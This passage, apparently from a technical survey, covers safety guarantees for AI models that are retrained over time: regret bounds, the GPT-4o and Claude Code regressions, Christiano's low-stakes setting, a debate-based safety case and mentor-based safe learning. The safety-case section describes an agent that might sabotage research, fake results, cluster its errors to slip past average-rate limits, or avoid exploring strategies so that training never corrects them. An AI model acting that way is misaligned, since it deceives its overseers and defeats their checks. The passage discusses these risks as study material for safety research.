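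Removing the habit took longer than restoring the old GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding product.

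The mentions of goblins were harmless and easy to count once investigators knew which words to search for. OpenAI's routine evaluations had not flagged them, and the first investigation began after users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A tendency to overstate confidence could spread in the same way and would be harder to find, because it can't be identified by searching for a single word.

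### When a product gets worse without retraining

A live product can also get worse while its model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
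|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write shorter responses | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of internal testing found no regression from the instruction to be brief. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic immediately removed the instruction.

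No training took place, so the loss did not change and there was no sequence of tasks in the theorem's sense. A proof that new weights stay inside a safe region would therefore not cover any of these changes. The case also shows why a decline after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it. The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks, and each affected different users. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. An outside observer who saw only the complaints could easily have blamed retraining.

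Anthropic could reverse all three changes, but it could not restore the work users had already lost. It now plans to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It will also give changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial period and release them gradually.

### Why published cases don't give a failure rate

Companies decide which problems to disclose. They have little reason to write about an update that caused no trouble, and they can't write about harm that nobody noticed. Suppose two companies each release 100 updates. The first releases 20 harmful updates and notices a tenth of them, while the second releases four and notices half. If both publish everything they notice, each publishes two accounts, even though the first released five times as many harmful updates.

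The companies' accounts are better evidence of how things can go wrong. The companies had access to training data, reward functions and internal tests that outsiders lack, and they described mistakes that embarrassed them. But they chose which details to publish, and the main explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy was an early assessment made within days of the rollback.

These cases also lack a control group that could show the combined effect of many updates. An A/B test does not show this effect because both groups use models that share almost all of their training history. A company could instead keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on one fixed version for a year and compare them with everyone else. Each group's requests would then reflect the models it had used, which is close to the comparison that policy regret requires. OpenAI and Cursor do not describe such a group in these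 accounts. For a coding agent, the company would have to assign whole teams to one group or the other, since programmers who share a code base inherit each other's code.

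## Safety guarantees that limit the total amount of error

The EWA-LL theorem holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so a developer could turn it into a safety guarantee just by changing the loss. If the loss on each task is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, the theorem limits how far the learner's average attack success rate can rise above that of the best representation on its list.

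With 16 representations and 10,000 tasks, the transfer term is 0.0118 per task. This adds up to 118 over all the tasks, which is as much excess loss as the model would incur by answering every harmful request on 118 tasks. With 200 examples per task, the within-task term is 0.1 per task, which adds another 1,000.

The bound also doesn't control when this loss arrives. A learner that has matched the best representation for 9,000 tasks could incur all 118 units in the last 1,000 without violating the bound. The bound is also relative to the best representation on the list. If even that representation answers half of all harmful requests, the learner can do the same and have no regret.

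Whether 118 bad tasks in 10,000 are acceptable depends on how much harm one of them can do.

### When a small average is enough

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described low-stakes settings, in which no small number of decisions can do serious harm. In such a setting, a developer needs only good average behaviour. A setting is low-stakes only if, among other things, AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) later built a detailed safety argument on this setting in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

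The formal version uses three quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of the whole outcome if the AI gives output y at decision t and an aligned model, one that does what people want, makes every later decision.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, or roughly the most damage one decision can do. (It has nothing to do with the distribution ρ in the EWA-LL theorem.)
- k is the retraining delay. The developer can train on everything up to decision t before the model makes decision t + k.

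The target is a total value that falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T over T decisions.

Suppose one decision can do at most £1,000 of damage, the delay k is 100 decisions and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the shortfall is at most £100 million, compared with a worst case of £1 billion. After 100 million decisions, it is at most £1 billion, compared with a worst case of £100 billion. The bound improves on the worst case only when the number of decisions T is greater than k², which is 10,000 here.

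The delay k is measured in decisions rather than days, so it can be very large for a popular model. The first users had the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for about five days. Even at one answer per user per week, ChatGPT would have given over 350 million answers in that time, and k² would be more than 10¹⁷.

For convex losses, a developer can lower the regret bound by running k copies of the learner in rotation. Each copy makes T/k decisions and receives feedback on each one before making the next, so the total regret is of order k√(T/k) = √(kT). In the example with a million decisions, the bound falls from £100 million to £10 million.

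Christiano's proof turns the long-run shortfall into a sum of separate decisions. Write yₜ for the model's output and y*ₜ for the aligned model's. Then Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ), because both sides describe the same future: the model's actual outputs up to decision t, followed by aligned ones. If k = 1, everything between the first and last terms cancels:

U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

For example, suppose the outcome would be worth 100 if an aligned model made every decision. The deployed model's first decision reduces this to 97, its second leaves it at 97, and its third reduces it to 92. The total shortfall is 3 + 0 + 5 = 8.

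This shortfall is a form of policy regret because it compares the outcome with the one an aligned model would have produced from the start. It can be analyzed one decision at a time because Uₜ includes all of each decision's later consequences. In the earlier example of the faulty database design, the first decision causes 999 failures, so ρ is 999 and the bound for 1,000 jobs is over 31,000 failures. The low-stakes condition therefore has the same role as bounded influence in Kim and colleagues' theorem and excludes the same irreversible cases.

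### Objections to the argument

Gradient descent would meet the target if the losses were convex, the aligned model never changed and the developer could calculate Uₜ. Christiano acknowledged that none of these conditions holds for a language model.

On convexity, he replied that if gradient descent can't find the best weights, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. Regret should be measured against the best model that training can actually find. A workable alignment method needs, in any case, an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. He also thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with a regret bound for neural networks, and said he would change his mind if the evidence showed otherwise.

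The fine-tuning experiments described earlier don't settle this, because those models lost their refusals when the new training data contained no harmful requests, whereas Christiano's argument assumes the model keeps training on whatever it encounters. Training on stored refusals kept harmful answers rare in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, which fits his expectation, but three training runs are a very short test of a claim about long sequences.

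The comparator changes because the model becomes more capable and should be compared with an aligned model of equal ability. Christiano gave two ways to handle this. Similar methods can bound regret against the best modified version of the learner itself, or the developer can compare every version with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training. The second option makes the comparator fixed again but harder to match early on.

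The missing objective is a more serious problem. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. Christiano therefore settled for a weaker goal, that the model do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know, rather than on every possible sequence. As with any proxy, an error of up to ε in the objective can add up to 2ε to the shortfall on each decision, so the total shortfall can grow in proportion to T rather than √T.

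He also warned that a situation can be dangerous even when each decision has low stakes. Even if safeguards meant that any big change took thousands of small steps, AI could still cause disaster if people didn't understand what the steps added up to. He studied the low-stakes setting to separate the search for a good objective from the problem of rare catastrophic failures.

The guarantee also holds only while retraining continues. If the developer freezes the model and users then send new kinds of requests, the regret bound no longer applies.

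### A safety case built on low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular deployment. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. They mainly worry that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out something like a research paper. The developers reset the data centre before the next session.

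The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
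3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε, during deployment.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

For the third claim, the company submits every answer and action to debate and retrains the model every k steps with the same reward as before. It also trains a separate checker model to debate each finished paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

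In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues add a term, ρε′T, to Christiano's bound, which makes it of order ρk√T + ρε′T. If k = 100 and ε′ = 0.001, the added term exceeds the first after ten billion decisions. However long the system runs, the bound per decision stays above 0.001ρ. Continued training can stop the error rate from drifting without removing the errors that debate itself leaves behind.

For the fourth claim, they assume that every error does as much damage as a hostile system could make it do, and argue that sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, Z, which is more than the error rate allows in one session. Suppose a session has 10,000 actions, the error rate ε is 0.001 and Z is 30. The average is then ten errors per session, and if errors were independent, about one session in four million would contain 30 or more. But the average would also be ten if every third session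 had 30 errors and the others had none. A model that was deliberately sabotaging research could concentrate its errors like this, so the argument needs a limit on the errors in each session, not just on the average.

Much of the evidence the safety case needs did not exist when Buhl and colleagues wrote it. A model might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, and they did not know how to rule this out. A debater might also win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation. They hoped a new debate protocol would prevent this, but it works only if small changes in the debaters' probabilities don't change the answer. They had no evidence yet that this condition holds. The human judgements behind the simulated judge could also be biased.

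They call the argument for online training straightforward, and ask for evidence that retraining is frequent enough and reaches all copies of the model. Calling it straightforward seems premature, because the argument depends on a regret bound that nobody has proved for neural networks. Online training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause serious harm than the developers had estimated.

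In a high-stakes setting, a few errors can cause unacceptable harm, so the fourth claim is false by definition. The third also fails, because retraining corrects an error only after it has done damage. A model could behave well in training, then cause harm when an opportunity arises in deployment. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating many candidate actions before the agent takes one, but they don't expect this to solve the problem completely. They describe the whole argument as "not strong with current techniques". However, they think some important deployments could be low-stakes, such as early systems that help with safety research under careful restrictions.

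### A separate limit for safety

If a single loss combines usefulness and safety, a model can offset more harmful answers by writing better code. Constrained online learning measures them separately. In each round, the learner commits to a choice xₜ, then sees a loss function fₜ and a constraint function gₜ. A choice x meets that round's safety limit if gₜ(x) ≤ 0. For example, if the limit is an attack success rate of 5%, a release with a rate of 8% has gₜ(xₜ) = 0.03. The theorems bound both the regret on fₜ and the total constraint violation.

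How one adds up the violation makes a big difference. The table compares three possible histories of ten releases, all with a 5% limit.

| Attack success rates | Signed total | Excesses only | Squared excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% nine times, then 41% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.130 |
| 8.6% every time | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.013 |
| 5% every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a signed total, nine very safe releases can cancel out one very unsafe release. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, criticised earlier work for allowing this and bounded the sum of squared excesses instead. Squaring penalises large violations heavily but gives small ones little weight. For example, an excess of 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds gives a squared total of 1 and a plain total of 100. Much recent work uses the plain total of the excesses, which never decreases.

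If the comparator is judged by a signed total, the fixed choice only has to stay within the limit on average. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that no algorithm can then keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds.

A small example shows why. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner chooses between a cautious option, which always has a loss of 1 and exactly meets the limit, and a risky option, which always has a loss of 0. The risky option exceeds the limit by 1 for the first 500 rounds, then either stays 1 below it or keeps exceeding it by 1 for the last 500. If it stays below, its signed total is zero, so it is an allowed comparator with no loss. The learner can't tell in advance which will happen, and in the first half it must choose one of the options at least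 250 times. If that is the cautious option, the learner's regret is at least 250 when the risky option later stays below the limit. If it is the risky option, the learner's violation is at least 250 when that option keeps exceeding the limit.

The theorems therefore usually compare the learner only with choices that meet the limit in every round. In the example, this excludes the risky option. Such a theorem guarantees nothing if no fixed choice meets every limit that will ever apply, including limits the developer hasn't thought of yet.

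Even a safe model can fail such a strict test by chance. A model with a true attack success rate of 4% will exceed a 5% limit on about one in six random samples of 240 requests. Yu and colleagues also study limits drawn independently from one distribution, where the comparator needs to meet them only on average. Regret is then of order √T and violation of order √T ln T. An earlier bound on violation was proportional to 1/ε, where ε was the margin by which some choice stayed below the limit, so it became useless when every good choice was close to the limit. The new bound needs no margin, but in this setting it covers only the signed total, so safe rounds can again cancel out unsafe ones.

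### Keeping both totals small

In 2024 Sinha and Vaze found a simple algorithm for limits that can change arbitrarily. As *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains, it reduces the problem to ordinary online learning on a substitute loss. Write Qₜ for the total of the excesses up to round t. In a version with an exponential penalty, the learner runs gradient descent on

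fₜ(x) + λ exp(λQₜ) × max(gₜ(x), 0).

The weight on safety grows exponentially as violations accumulate. For a comparator that always meets the limit, the penalty is zero. The learner's penalties add up to at least exp(λQ_T) − 1. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent keeps the regret on the substitute loss below a[1 + λ exp(λQ_T)], where a is proportional to √T. Setting λ = 1/(2a) gives

regret on f + ½ exp(λQ_T) ≤ a + 1.

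The regret is therefore at most a + 1. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret can't be lower than −T, so exp(λQ_T) is at most 2(T + a + 1). Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the total violation is at most of order √T ln T. For 10,000 rounds, with the diameter D and the steepest slope G both equal to 1, the bounds are about 142 for regret and 2,800 for violation.

Vaze and Sinha's later algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint so far. The learner can therefore violate a constraint only in the round that reveals it. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, proved that with two parameters the algorithm's total violation is at most 4GDT^(1/3). In their proof, every violation cuts a piece off the region of choices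 that are still permitted, which reduces the region's area or perimeter. Both are limited from the start, so the total violation is limited too.

The table shows how violation grows when regret is of order √T, with all constants set to 1.

| Algorithm | Order of violation | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing penalty (Sinha and Vaze) | √T ln T | 921 | 13,816 |
| Projection, any number of parameters | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
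| Projection, two parameters | T^(1/3) | 22 | 100 |

Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze conjectured that the violation for two parameters might stop growing. A few months later, they ruled this out in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026). They construct a sequence of constraints on which the projection algorithm's violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)) for d parameters. This is T^(1/4) for two parameters and practically √T for the 98,000 trainable numbers in the LoRA example. The bound applies only to this algorithm, so a different one might do better.

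Total violation is much easier to bound when every constraint limits each parameter to an interval. Each violation of a parameter's limit permanently uses up part of that parameter's interval, so total violation can't exceed G times the combined length of all the intervals, however many rounds there are. The boxes that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use to describe safe regions of weight settings are constraints of this kind. For a model with many parameters, though, the combined length can be very large.

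*An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) gives bounds that depend on prediction error instead of the number of rounds, T, so accurate predictions tighten them. If the learner's total squared error in predicting the constraints is 100 after a million rounds, the violation bound contains √100 = 10 in place of √T = 1,000.

For repeated model updates, a total violation of order √T has much the same drawback as regret. With a 5% limit on the share of harmful requests answered and a constant of 1, it allows 105 of 10,000 releases to answer every harmful request. Its advantage over regret is that good performance on other tasks can't offset those failures.

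The theorems also require fₜ and gₜ to be convex, which they are not when a developer fine-tunes the network itself. The learner must also know the constraint function after each round, but a developer has only test results for the model it released.

### Safety limits carried from task to task

None of these algorithms has a shared representation and a separate part for each task. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) combines that structure with safety limits, for controllers of robots and similar systems. The parameters for task t are αₜ = Lsₜ, where all tasks share the matrix L and each task has its own sₜ. L and sₜ correspond roughly to g and hₜ. Each task has known limits of the form Aₜαₜ ≤ bₜ, which can restrict quantities such as the torque on a joint.

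After each round, the algorithm updates L and the task-specific parts without regard to safety, then moves them to values that satisfy the limits of every task so far. A change to L that helps a new task therefore can't make the controller for an old one break its limits, which matters because the learner may meet an old task again at any time. Total regret against any fixed safe choice is of order √R after R rounds.

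This is close to an inherited safety guarantee, but it requires known limits that can be written as linear inequalities in the controller's parameters. Nobody can write "don't help build a weapon" as such an inequality in a language model's weights. The algorithm also imposes a task's limits only after seeing its first data, so the theorem doesn't ensure that the first controller on a new task is safe. The loss also isn't convex in L and sₜ together, so Bou Ammar and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation around the previous solution, and the proof bounds regret only on that approximation.

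Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the original theorem, since their guarantee carries over the safety bound of a within-task learner. That learner, CRPO, improves its reward while it meets the limits and otherwise works on reducing one of the violations. After M steps on a task, its lost reward and its constraint violation have the same upper bound:

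2K/(αM) + cα,

where α is the learning rate, c is a constant and K measures how far the starting policy is from the best one for the task. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) With the best learning rate, reducing K to a quarter halves the bound.

Like Khodak and colleagues, they treat this bound as a loss and learn a starting policy that makes it small. If the learner finds out the best policy after each task, the average violation over T tasks is at most of order

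√[(ln T)/T + D²]/√M,

where D² is the average K from the best common starting policy. With M = 400, D = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, this is 0.012 after 100 tasks and 0.0052 after 10,000. It never falls below 0.005, so total violation can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. In practice the learner has to estimate the best policies, which adds an error term and makes the bound fall more slowly.

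The definition of average violation uses a signed sum, so a task well below its limit can cancel out one above its limit. However, the proof bounds the violation on each task by a nonnegative number and then averages those numbers, so the same bound holds even if tasks below their limits count as zero.

A bigger gap is that the guarantee covers only the policy CRPO returns after M steps, and a robot could break something during those steps. Khattar and colleagues list zero violation as future work. In simulated control problems, training from their method's starting point reached high rewards and low violations faster than training from other starting points. On Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, starting from a policy trained on another task gave high rewards but satisfied neither constraint.

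### No violation in any round

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the learner tries on a new task meets the limit. The learner first practises in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and finds good policies for many sample tasks and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. On the real task, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in a more rewarding one, as long as the results match what it saw in the simulator.

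The size of the first step depends on how cautious the safe policy is. Suppose total constraint values can range from −10 to 10, the limit is 0, and the safe policy's value is 1. Ignoring estimation errors, the learner at first uses the new policy in about one run in 21. Even if the new policy scores −10, the mixture of the two policies stays on the safe side of the limit.

But this safety holds only on average across runs. The learner picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Suppose the cautious policy scores 0.1 and the new one −0.9. A mixture that uses the new policy in a tenth of runs averages exactly 0, so it counts as safe under "no violation in any round", even though one run in ten follows an unsafe policy.

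The assumptions are also strong. Real tasks must come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and a single policy must be safe on every task with some margin. The algorithm also requires a lot of simulation. The failure probability is at most 26δ + 9δ ln C, where C measures how varied the tasks are and δ is a number the developer chooses. With δ = 0.001 and C = 100, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 93%, and the algorithm starts by sampling about 48 million simulated tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a grid of 49 squares, where it learned faster than other safe methods.

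*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) looks at individual runs instead of average costs. Its method estimates the probability that the agent will avoid unsafe regions forever, given its physical state and what it believes about the current task, and uses this estimate to filter out dangerous actions. Because the agent learns the estimate from experience, the filter can let a dangerous action through if the estimate is wrong.

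## Guarantees when one error cannot be undone

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds. Its average loss is 0.001 per round, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A learner whose risk per round is 1/√T over T rounds counts as no-regret in the textbook sense, yet over a million rounds it is practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

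The low-stakes setting excludes errors that cannot be undone. To keep the overall chance of catastrophe at 1%, the average risk per round must be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 rounds and one in 100 million for a million rounds. The risk per round must therefore fall faster than 1/T, and total regret, not just average regret, must go to zero.

### A mentor and a product of probabilities

Plaut and colleagues, who raised this objection to average regret, propose an alternative. In round t, the agent sees an input xₜ and picks an action yₜ. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, even if the rounds are not independent.

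Instead of acting alone, the agent can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon. The mentor shows what they would do with the current input, and the agent does the same. If mₜ is the mentor's action for input xₜ, then

regret = μ₁(x₁, m₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, m_T) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99.9% and the agent with probability 98.9%, the regret is 0.01. The goal is subconstant regret, meaning that the expected difference goes to zero as T grows. An agent that always asks the mentor has no regret, so Plaut and colleagues also require the share of rounds in which it asks to go to zero.

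The agent sets its parameters according to the number of rounds, T, so an agent that must run for a million rounds is more careful from the first round than one that must run for a thousand. Subconstant regret therefore doesn't mean that the risk already taken shrinks during a run.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor. To apply an answer to new inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation:

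|μₜ(x, mentor's action for x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The assumption is that copying what the mentor did in a similar case adds little risk. A spot of 3 mm on an X-ray and one of 3.1 mm usually need the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption can still hold, but only if the measure of distance between cases puts these two far apart.

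### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Theorem 4.1 shows that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and two actions. It divides the interval into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the edges, but falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint. Because the payoffs match at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in the others.

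With a million rounds, L = 1 and f = 10,000, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong half the time in the rest. A wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, so the risk per round is about 0.001%. But the probability that the agent gets through all million rounds without a catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

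The number of sections must be between the number of requests and T. With fewer sections than requests, the agent could ask in every section. With a million sections, wrong actions would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe with probability at least 61%.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The construction relies on a mentor whose policy can switch between actions any number of times. The positive result rules this out by assuming the policy belongs to a known class Π of limited complexity. One version of the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. This requirement excludes even simple threshold rules such as "refuse above 0.7", because the adversary can always choose an input between the highest known "accept" and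 the lowest known "refuse" to force another mistake.

The other version requires only a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which threshold rules have. However, the inputs must be smooth, meaning that no region can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

With two possible actions and inputs described by n numbers, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Replace Π with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give them equal weights.
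2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small probability p. After each of these requests, reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If it is more than ε^(1/n) away, ask the mentor, copy the answer and store the new input.
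5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Steps 1 to 3 are a standard online learner, similar to the one that EWA-LL uses for representations. It limits the number of mistakes to the order of εT, ignoring logarithms and constants. Step 4 limits the extra risk of each mistake to L × ε^(1/n). Multiplying the two gives a regret of order T × ε^(1+1/n). Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives Theorem 5.2:

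regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and requests of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For a million rounds in one dimension, ε is 0.0001. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each with an extra risk of at most about 0.0001, so the regret is about 0.01.

This argument depends on local generalisation. If any departure from the mentor's action meant certain catastrophe, the agent could not make a single mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that in that case no algorithm can succeed in general without asking the mentor too often, even with smooth inputs and a simple class of policies.

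### The cost of many dimensions

Inputs to a language model have far more than one dimension. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) represented each text as an embedding, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers from a small Qwen model. The table applies Theorem 5.2 to a million rounds, with all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored.

| Dimensions of the input | Regret | Requests for help |
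|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 896 | 0.99 | 996,000 |

In ten dimensions, the agent asks for help in almost three quarters of the rounds, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe may still be 52 percentage points lower than the mentor's. Reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds. With 896 dimensions, the agent asks for help in almost every round, and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

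The agent needs a stored example near every input it may meet. At a spacing of 0.1, about ten examples cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs about ten billion. In practice, the agent may need fewer if real inputs lie close to a surface with few dimensions, since it would have to cover only that surface. It would still need a measure of distance that reflects risk, and nobody has shown that a language model's embeddings provide one.

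The omitted factors make the figures worse. The regret bound also contains ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds and would raise the first figure from 0.01 to 0.14. For smooth inputs, the list of policies can reach a size of (41/ε)^d, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. With ε = 0.0001 and d = 10, that is about 10^56 policies, which makes the computation as infeasible as running EWA-LL on every possible LoRA adapter.

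### When actions change what comes next

The first theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. It leaves open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change its situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can do both under similar assumptions.

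Their measure is a form of policy regret, based on rewards and with the mentor as the comparator. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a learner that normally sees the right answer after every round, and show the answer only in randomly chosen rounds. If it sees k answers in T rounds, its bound on mistakes grows by a factor of T/k at most.
2. Make the learner ask whenever an input is more than ε from the relevant stored examples. The total extra risk is then at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
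3. Apply this bound to the risk of ending up in different states from the mentor. If the total risk is R, the agent loses at most about R × T in reward, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Regret and the number of requests are then both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension. For a million rounds, this expression is about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. Average regret goes to zero, but in ten dimensions it is still above 0.5 after a million rounds.

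Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

They also say that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know the number of rounds, T, in advance. For example, the agent would plan for 1,000 rounds, then start again with a plan for 2,000, doubling each time. This works for average regret but not for subconstant regret, because later caution can't undo a catastrophe in the first 1,000 rounds. In one dimension, their bound on the risk of catastrophe is about 0.03 for a million rounds planned from the start. With doubling, the bounds for the separate phases add up to 0.92. This is a practical problem because a company rarely knows how many requests a deployed model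 will handle.

### Declining to act when there is no mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 and can cause an unlimited loss. The agent starts with a policy that works well on typical inputs, and rewards can change only gradually as inputs become less typical.

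Two negative results show how much caution the agent needs. If the average distance of inputs from the typical case is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If all T inputs are at distance T from the typical case, no agent can learn safely, because acting might earn 1 every time or lose about LT the first time, and the agent can only find out which by acting.

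The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the typical case, and stops acting in parts of that region where past results show harm. For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, average regret goes to zero, but the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. The approach also requires that declining to act is harmless, which is plausible for a chatbot but not for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

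### Bayesian agents that defer

An older approach uses probabilities instead of distances. The agent has a list of hypotheses about the world, updates its belief in each as evidence arrives, and asks for help when the hypotheses differ on what is safe.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with traps, states that permanently reduce the reward the agent can get. Each of N hypotheses describes how the environment works and how a mentor behaves. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability.

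The agent regularly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the mentor might take that action. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor to act, which also helps it learn because the hypotheses disagree about what the mentor will do.

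With a planning horizon of h rounds, average regret is of order h^(−1/4) and the number of requests is of order h^(1/4). If h is a million and the constants are 1, average regret is about 0.03 and there are about 32 requests. This agent can also become much better than its mentor, unlike the agents of Plaut and colleagues, because the mentor has to take the best action only occasionally.

But both bounds also grow in proportion to N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Ten hypotheses multiply them by 32, which makes the regret bound useless, at about 1. With a hundred hypotheses, the horizon would have to be about 10^16 rounds to bring the regret bound down to 0.1. The proof also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a language model is almost never in exactly the same situation twice.

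*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses. The agent takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

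Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Take the true model of the world and make a copy in which the reward is zero forever once E happens. Until then, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to the original. If β is close enough to 1, the agent's worst case therefore includes the copy, and causing E looks worthless. The agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

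(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is how probable the copy is relative to it. If both are 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999.

Nobody has to describe E in advance, which helps when designers can't list every way a system might fail. However, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's performance eventually matches the mentor's, with no bound on how long this takes. The agent is also computationally intractable for all but very simple sets of hypotheses.

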